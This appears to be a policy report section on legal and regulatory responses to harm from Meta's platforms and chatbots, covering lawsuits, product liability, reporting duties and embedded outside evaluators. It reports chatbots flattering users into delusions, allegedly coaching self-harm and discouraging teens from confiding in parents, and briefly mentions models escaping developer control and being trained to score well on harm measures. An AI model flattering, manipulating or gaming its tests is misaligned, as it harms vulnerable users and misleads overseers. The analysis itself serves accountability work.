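On 26 August 2026, before the federal case reached a verdict, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, as described in JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas reached its own agreement for more than $1 billion, bringing the total to about $18 billion. Only New Mexico and Florida stayed out, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). The trial had opened eight days before the settlement, which came the day after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified.

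Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the main agreement the same day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement is not evidence that it knew of any harm. In June the judge had refused to decide the case without a trial, partly because the two sides disagreed about what Meta knew of its under-13 users. The settlement leaves that dispute unresolved. It does not stop individuals or school districts from pursuing their own cases, but they can't use the agreement to prove that Meta is liable.

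The main agreement guarantees about $12.2 billion and could cost Meta up to $17.2 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). This includes $459 million to settle separate complaints about sharing users' data. Meta owes the remaining $5 billion only if two conditions hold:

- Snap, TikTok and YouTube are all subject to equivalent time limits, whether by agreement, by law or voluntarily with an outside audit.
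- Those with annual profits above $10 billion owe the states at least as much as Meta's conditional payments.

Spread evenly over ten years, $18 billion is $1.8 billion a year, or 0.9 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. The guaranteed yearly instalments in the main agreement are about $1.17 billion, or 0.6 per cent. The payments are a larger share of profit, and Meta expected to record an expense of about $10 billion in a single quarter, which is large enough to concern any board. Whether the payments will deter other companies depends on how much Meta earned from the behaviour, which is not public. If under-18s brought in only 1 per cent of Meta's revenue, that would be about $2 billion a year, more than the average yearly payment.

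The product changes may cost Meta more than the money it pays. By default, under-18s will be limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and blocked from both apps between midnight and 6 am, though they can still send messages. Only a parent can loosen these limits. Time spent messaging or watching videos at least 22 minutes long doesn't count towards the two hours. The limits last five years, but if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent rules, the limits can run for the full ten years and tighten to one hour per app, with a block from 10 pm to 7 am. This partly solves the problem of a company losing users to its rivals when it acts alone. Meta has publicly urged its competitors to join.

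Meta also accepted some measures that the New Mexico judge had refused to order, including an independent auditor and a chronological feed that teenagers can choose as their default. It agreed to ban under-18s from using filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, which Zuckerberg had declined to do for lack of clear evidence. A company can agree to changes that a court might have no power to impose, so a settlement can do more for users than a verdict, even though it leaves the facts undecided.

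### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

In August 2025 Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court. They allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn users of the danger and that it was negligent. They say the company's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet nobody intervened. In October 2025 they also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on conversations about suicide to keep people engaged. Proof of this would support a finding of conscious disregard rather than carelessness.

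OpenAI answered that Adam had broken its terms of use, which require under-18s to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts long before he used it.

OpenAI's argument from its terms of use is weak if the company could foresee that distressed teenagers would ignore them. In New Mexico, the judge criticised Meta for its "exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as instructed, and held that such misuse was to be expected. That ruling doesn't bind a California court, but its reasoning applies equally to ChatGPT. OpenAI has a more serious defence in Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, because they bear on whether ChatGPT caused his death. But KGM won in Los Angeles even though Meta blamed her home life.

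Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025. Four concern people who killed themselves, and three come from people who say ChatGPT harmed their mental health. One of those three is Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter whom ChatGPT convinced that he had made a mathematical discovery. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI ignored internal warnings about sycophancy and rushed the testing of GPT-4o.

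To prove knowledge, the claimants will have to match each warning to the right version and date. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, but its most damaging admissions concern the update of late April 2025. Adam Raine died about two weeks before that update, so the admissions are weak evidence of what OpenAI knew while he was using ChatGPT. They are better evidence for someone the chatbot harmed that summer, after OpenAI had recognised the danger and gone back to GG, the earlier version.

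States have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed its case in June 2026. In October, Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued under their consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have discussed with it.

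OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and reminds users to take breaks. It said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. These averages are reassuring about the typical teenager but not about the few who use it for hours, and OpenAI's own study with MIT found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users. OpenAI has a better answer to the charge of deception, because its system cards include test results showing where some new models did worse than their predecessors. The states could reply that few parents read system cards. The New Mexico judge similarly found that Meta's published reports did not adequately warn users.

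California's public nuisance suit of November 2026 is about how AI was tested, not about keeping a harmful behaviour for the sake of engagement.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Under US product liability law, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. This strict liability generally doesn't apply to services or ideas, so whether it covers chatbots depends largely on how courts classify them. If courts treat ChatGPT as a service, the claimants will probably have to prove negligence, and what OpenAI knew will matter more.

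In May 2025 Anne Conway, the federal judge in Florida hearing Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but Conway was not prepared to accept at that stage that they were speech. The ruling was preliminary, and Conway assumed for it that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties settled before an appeal court could review it.

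Sycophancy does not fit neatly into the distinction between design and ideas. It reaches users as words, but it comes from training choices, such as how much weight to give users' approval. A claim that OpenAI trained the model to flatter everyone looks like a claim about design, while a claim about one false sentence looks more like a claim about ideas.

Section 230 will probably protect chatbot companies less than it has protected social networks, because it covers information that someone else provides, and ChatGPT generates its own answers.

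### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive avoids part of this argument by defining software, including AI systems, as a product. Each member state must pass laws to implement it, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was negligent or knew of the defect. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health, so a psychotic episode could count, but ordinary unhappiness would not.

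Under the directive, a manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that appeared only after it sold the product. It can't use that defence if the defect came from a software update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If an update made a chatbot dangerously sycophantic, its developer couldn't escape liability by showing that the original version had been safe.

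Claimants will find it easier to obtain a company's internal research. Once they have made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, if the claimant shows that it is likely.

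A company can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has excluded this defence. The test is whether the defect could have been discovered, not whether the company's staff had found it. A company that avoids studying its product therefore gains much less than it would in a case that depends on what it knew.

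However, the directive's preamble says that information is not a product, so European courts may face the same difficulty as Judge Conway in separating a chatbot's design from what it tells people. The directive also provides only for compensation, not punishment, so under it a company that knew about a harm would owe an injured user the same amount as one that had never looked for it.

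## What should a company owe once it has found the behaviour?

When lawsuits reveal what a company knew, they tend to do so years after the harm. Duties that begin when a company finds the harmful behaviour could protect users sooner, and several already exist for other products. Deciding what should trigger such duties is difficult for a chatbot, which changes every few weeks and does its harm in private conversations.

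### Duties inside the company

A company's simplest duty is to record what it decides to do about the behaviour. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) asked who had authorised the April 2025 update to ChatGPT and what threshold it had to meet. One named executive would sign a short record of the finding, the available fixes, their expected cost, the reason for the choice and a date for reviewing it. OpenAI has promised to approve its models' behaviour explicitly at each launch, but not to name the person who approves it. The main objection is that the record could become evidence in court, so lawyers would make it as vague as possible. A fixed form would help by requiring specific answers, such as how many people the behaviour probably harms.

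A second proposal would give someone outside the growth team the power to block a launch. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to have compliance staff who are independent of the product teams and whose head reports directly to the board, but it doesn't give them a veto. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators' work may not achieve much if it has little influence on actual decisions.

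A safety team that could veto any launch would probably be too cautious. A narrower veto would apply only when a model exceeds a limit set in advance, and the chief executive could override it in writing. Suppose OpenAI had decided that the failure rate on its mental health test could not rise by more than half. GPT-5.1 Instant would have exceeded that limit, because its failure rate rose from 5.6 to 11.7 per cent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would then have had to fix the model or override the veto in writing.

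The company could also have to justify keeping a harmful behaviour, instead of its safety staff having to justify removing it. British workplace law already puts this burden on employers, and the DSA requires the largest platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify. The burden should begin only when the company has measured an effect, or strongly suspects one that it could easily test for and hasn't. Otherwise, because almost any popular feature harms someone, a company could spend all its time writing justifications.

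### Duties to people outside

Many safety laws set a deadline for telling a regulator. A similar rule for chatbots could produce too many reports. OpenAI estimates that 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the company had 15 days to report each case, it could have about 1.2 million reports in progress at any time, most of them about people ChatGPT had not harmed. It would be more useful to report the rate of such signs for each version of the model, and to report deaths and other grave cases separately.

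The company could also have to warn its users, one of the subjects Georgetown Law's technologists raised. A chatbot company can message every account that used a particular version, whereas a carmaker has to trace its customers. The objection is that people ignore notices, and someone with a delusion may see one as part of an imagined plot. In a general notice, the company should tell users which dates were affected and what the model did wrong. It should ask clinicians how to contact the users who had the most serious conversations.

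A company that announces a fix should also keep measuring the harm, because the fix may fail or a later update may undo it. To estimate a rate of 0.07 per cent to within a tenth of its value, it would need to classify the conversations of about 550,000 users. That is practical for OpenAI, since its study with MIT searched nearly 40 million interactions. The objection is that this intrudes on users' privacy, because even if software did most of the counting and reported only totals, people would still have to read some conversations to check its accuracy.

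Companies could be required to share internal research and to protect the staff who conduct it. The Harvard working paper *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* proposes that companies share their data with a watchdog made up of regulators, academics and affected communities. It argues that outsiders lack the test results they need to find harms and choose remedies that won't backfire. Companies would object that the watchdog could leak trade secrets or users' data, and that risk is a reason to limit who sees the raw data.

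The strongest duty would be to obey a recall order. Recalling a chatbot would usually mean going back to an earlier version, which took OpenAI about 24 hours in April 2025. This makes a recall much cheaper than it is for a carmaker, though it can distress users who are attached to the withdrawn version. The more serious objection is that a government that can withdraw a chatbot for feeding delusions might be tempted to withdraw one whose opinions it dislikes. Any order should therefore have to identify a measured harm, and the company should be able to challenge the order quickly in court.

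### Medicines, vehicles and consumer products

Under US law, makers of many physical products have duties that continue after the sale. The deadlines below come from the federal regulations on drug safety reports, vehicle defects and hazardous consumer products.

| Product | What starts the clock | Deadline for telling the regulator | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | News of a serious event that the label doesn't mention, whether or not the drug caused it | 15 calendar days | A compulsory study or new warning, though regulators usually have to request a recall |
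| Vehicles | The maker's decision that a defect affects safety | 5 working days | Letters to owners within 60 days of the report, a free repair and, if necessary, a compulsory recall |
| Consumer products | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that the product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours, after an investigation of normally no more than 10 working days | An order to repair, replace or refund |

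The rule for vehicles has the weakest trigger, because the reporting deadline runs from when the company decides that it has a safety defect. General Motors staff seriously suspected the Cobalt's ignition switch by 2011, but GM didn't recall the car until 2014. It paid a $35 million penalty, then the legal maximum, for reporting the defect late. Under a similar rule, a chatbot company could study a behaviour for years without ever deciding that it was dangerous.

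The rule for consumer products handles this better. The Consumer Product Safety Commission treats a company as informed once the information reaches an employee who can understand its significance, and allows five working days for it to reach the person responsible for reporting. The Commission also counts what the company would have known with reasonable care. This is close to the standard proposed earlier for deciding what a company knows.

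The medicines rule is useful because companies must report a reaction before anyone has proved that the drug caused it. One patient's heart attack may have nothing to do with a new drug, but a regulator who sees reports from everywhere can spot a pattern. However, a company doesn't have to send a 15-day report about a reaction that the label already describes. If chatbot companies had the same exemption, they would avoid reporting by warning that their models "may sometimes be too agreeable". A chatbot rule should therefore require a report when a known problem gets worse, even if the company has already warned about it.

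Some parts of these rules don't carry over to AI. An investigator can take an ignition switch apart years later, but a withdrawn model may no longer be running anywhere. The company should have to keep a working copy of the model and its system prompt so that others can test it, and to give each version a distinct label. GM's investigators lost years because an engineer changed the switch without changing its part number. A chatbot company that silently edits its system prompt creates the same problem. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, and it didn't announce the April 2025 one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

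### Would psychological harm trigger a report today?

US laws written for AI mostly require reports about catastrophes. The EU's rules extend to more ordinary harm, but it isn't yet clear how fully they apply to private chatbot conversations.

| Rule | When it applies | Does widespread psychological harm trigger a report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | ChatGPT must comply by January 2027 | No incident report, but the risk assessment must cover mental well-being | Yearly, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks |
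| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Since August 2025, or from August 2027 for models already on the market | Yes, if the model seriously harms someone's health | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 15 days, or 10 for a death |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 for listed uses | Yes, but ordinary chat is not a listed use | 15 days, or 10 for a death |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
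| California's SB 243 | Since January 2026, with reports from July 2027 | Only a count of referrals to crisis services, with a description of safeguards | Yearly |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No | 72 hours |

SB 53 covers developers of the most powerful models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. Under that definition, a developer would probably not have to report 60 separate deaths resulting from delusions its chatbot had encouraged. The law protects only certain staff who warn of catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law itself, so someone who reported a model for flattering users would have to rely on other employment laws. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter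 reporting deadline, but the incidents it covers are similarly limited.

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, so it is much closer to the harm in question. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be children to take a break. They must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis line, but this number is a poor measure of harm. It would rise if the chatbot made more people suicidal, and also if the chatbot became better at noticing people who already were. SB 243 also lets people sue if a breach of its rules injures them, which may have more effect than the yearly report.

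None of the three main US federal proposals for regulating the most advanced AI had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A user flattered into a delusion by a chatbot might not count as a third party, and the final wording of the bills would determine whether flattery could make a model "dangerous".

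The EU's AI Act has the most useful trigger for reporting. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, which include serious harm to a person's mental or physical health under the code of practice. One person's psychotic episode could therefore require a report. But the duty applies only if the developer has reason to suspect that its model contributed, which gives the developer another reason not to investigate. The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems are further off. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the necessary technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act*.

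The Act also bans some behaviour outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation, banned since February 2025, and tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, banned from December 2026. The ban on these tools targets what Grok did. Sycophancy fits the manipulation ban less well, because the law refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and training can produce flattery that nobody intended. A company that had measured the flattery and kept it would find it harder to argue that it was unintended.

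On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to children and to users' physical and mental well-being, undergo independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). But the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that ordinary chat could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess too. If the Commission disagrees, these duties may not cover the conversations that matter most, such as those in which a lonely person confides in ChatGPT, because they usually don't involve a web search.

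### The outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two AI companies began letting outsiders work inside them. One of them, Anthropic, announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

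Anthropic used that right to redact in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, although METR could tell them what kind of evidence was missing. A report on sycophancy should need fewer redactions, because publishing the share of users a model misleads would embarrass the company but wouldn't help a rival build a better model.

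These terms are better than the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from a report Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have stopped them publishing, but it didn't, and it made no redactions.

In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They provide for a six-week visit starting in early December, with access to a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of confidential information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety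 committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give outsiders the same access as employees. He also quotes Apollo's terms, under which it can publish what it learns from interviews with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so.

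Under these terms, an assessor inside OpenAI could have noticed that the company had no sycophancy test and reported this to the board's committee before HH, the flattering update, went out in April 2025. The directors could not then have said they didn't know. But the assessor couldn't have warned the public about HH while it was still an internal model, or published what the testers said about it without OpenAI's confirmation. OpenAI and its employees still disagree about what the testers said.

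The larger problem is that the published assignments mostly cover other dangers. Apollo's team of six will spend four months looking for models that try to escape their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will examine misbehaviour during a large training run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models. Transluce's assignment is the most relevant, because it will check how well OpenAI's tests detect manipulation. But Transluce doesn't list access to A/B tests, return rates or users' complaints, which would show whether a company was keeping a harmful behaviour because people liked it.

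Critics also doubt that the assessors are independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies. He adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This is the more serious problem, because people can still criticise their friends, but Anthropic could remove an assessor after a serious quarrel.

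Being paid by the company under evaluation is less of a problem for the nonprofits. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it free access to models. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) points out that there are also no agreed standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. A law could settle evaluators' access and funding, and add harm to users to the list of things they inspect.

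### What would have been due in 2025?

None of the AI rules in the table above would have required OpenAI to report the sycophancy of GPT-4o between March and August 2025. The American laws weren't in force. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents began on 2 August, but GPT-4o was already on the market, so OpenAI had until August 2027 to make it comply.

Suppose instead that the proposed duties had applied, with deadlines borrowed from other products.

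| What happened | What OpenAI would have owed | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives had received strange emails from users by the end of March | An investigation within 10 working days | The executive responsible | 14 April |
| Testers thought HH felt off | A signed decision to launch | OpenAI's records | Before 24 April |
| OpenAI recognised on 27 April that HH was misbehaving | A report within 24 hours | Regulator | 28 April |
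| The same discovery | A notice within 60 days of the report | Everyone who had used HH | 27 June |
| OpenAI began restoring GG, the March version, on 28 April | A signed justification, and a sycophancy test within 10 working days | Regulator | 12 May for the test |
| OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August | A justification, a warning and a final date | Regulator and subscribers | Before its return |
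| Adam Raine's parents sued on 26 August | A report of a death within 15 days, with no admission of cause | Regulator | 10 September |

The report on HH would have achieved little, since OpenAI was already withdrawing the update and published a long explanation that week. The first deadline might have helped more, because searching in early April for conversations like those in the emails would have given OpenAI a baseline for HH and perhaps a reason to take the testers' unease more seriously. The emails alone probably wouldn't have justified a report, because they showed that something odd was happening but not that ChatGPT had injured anyone.

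The duties would have had the most effect on the decision to restore GG. OpenAI had not measured how sycophantic GG was, and the duties would have required a test by 12 May. If GG had done badly, OpenAI might still have kept it as the default for hundreds of millions of people, but it would have had to explain why in writing. That explanation would have come at about the time that Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter, was becoming convinced that he had made a mathematical discovery.

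None of this would have helped Adam Raine, who died before the first deadline. According to his parents' lawsuit, OpenAI's own software had flagged his conversations for self-harm. A duty to act on grave warnings in a single conversation would have been the most likely to save him, and reporting a model's average behaviour to a regulator does not replace it.

### Will companies stop looking?

If a company must report every harmful behaviour it finds, issue a warning and perhaps recall the system, it has another reason not to look. One proposed remedy is to protect companies' research from being used against them in court, but this can make things worse if used alone.

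In the earlier example of a possibly harmful feature, not studying it costs the company $10 million on average, and studying it costs $20 million because the company will remove the feature if the result is bad. Now suppose a law keeps the study out of court completely. A company that finds harm can keep the feature and pay only the damages it would have owed without the study. It no longer loses anything by doing the study, but it also has no reason to act on the result.

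The protection could apply only if the company fixes the problem. That restores its reason to fix what it finds, but in this example looking still costs $20 million and not looking costs $10 million. To change the company's choice, the law has to make not looking more expensive. A $15 million fine for skipping a required study would raise the cost of not looking to $25 million, and the company would do the study.

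Since 2007, US law has let drug regulators order a company to study an approved medicine if there are signs of a serious risk. A regulator for chatbots could do the same after, say, a cluster of hospital admissions or a sharp rise in complaints. The company might design a weak study, as the former Meta researcher Jason Sattizahn alleges Meta's lawyers did. The regulator should therefore approve the method and the measure of harm before the study begins, and the company should have to submit the result whatever it is.

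A limited form of legal protection would still be fair. Drug companies and makers of consumer products can report a danger without admitting that their product caused it. US hospitals get further protection under a 2005 law, which generally keeps the analysis they prepare for outside patient safety organisations confidential but doesn't cover patients' medical records. A similar rule for AI companies could protect staff's candid discussion of what went wrong while leaving the test results, the dates and the final decision open to the courts. An injured user could hardly prove what the company knew without that evidence.

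Required studies would also answer part of Mark Zuckerberg's complaint that the company that studies its own harms most closely ends up looking worst. If OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic all had to measure delusion and dependence in the same way, a company with bad results would no longer stand out just because it was the only one to measure them. The measure would have to change from time to time, because companies would soon train their models to do well on it.
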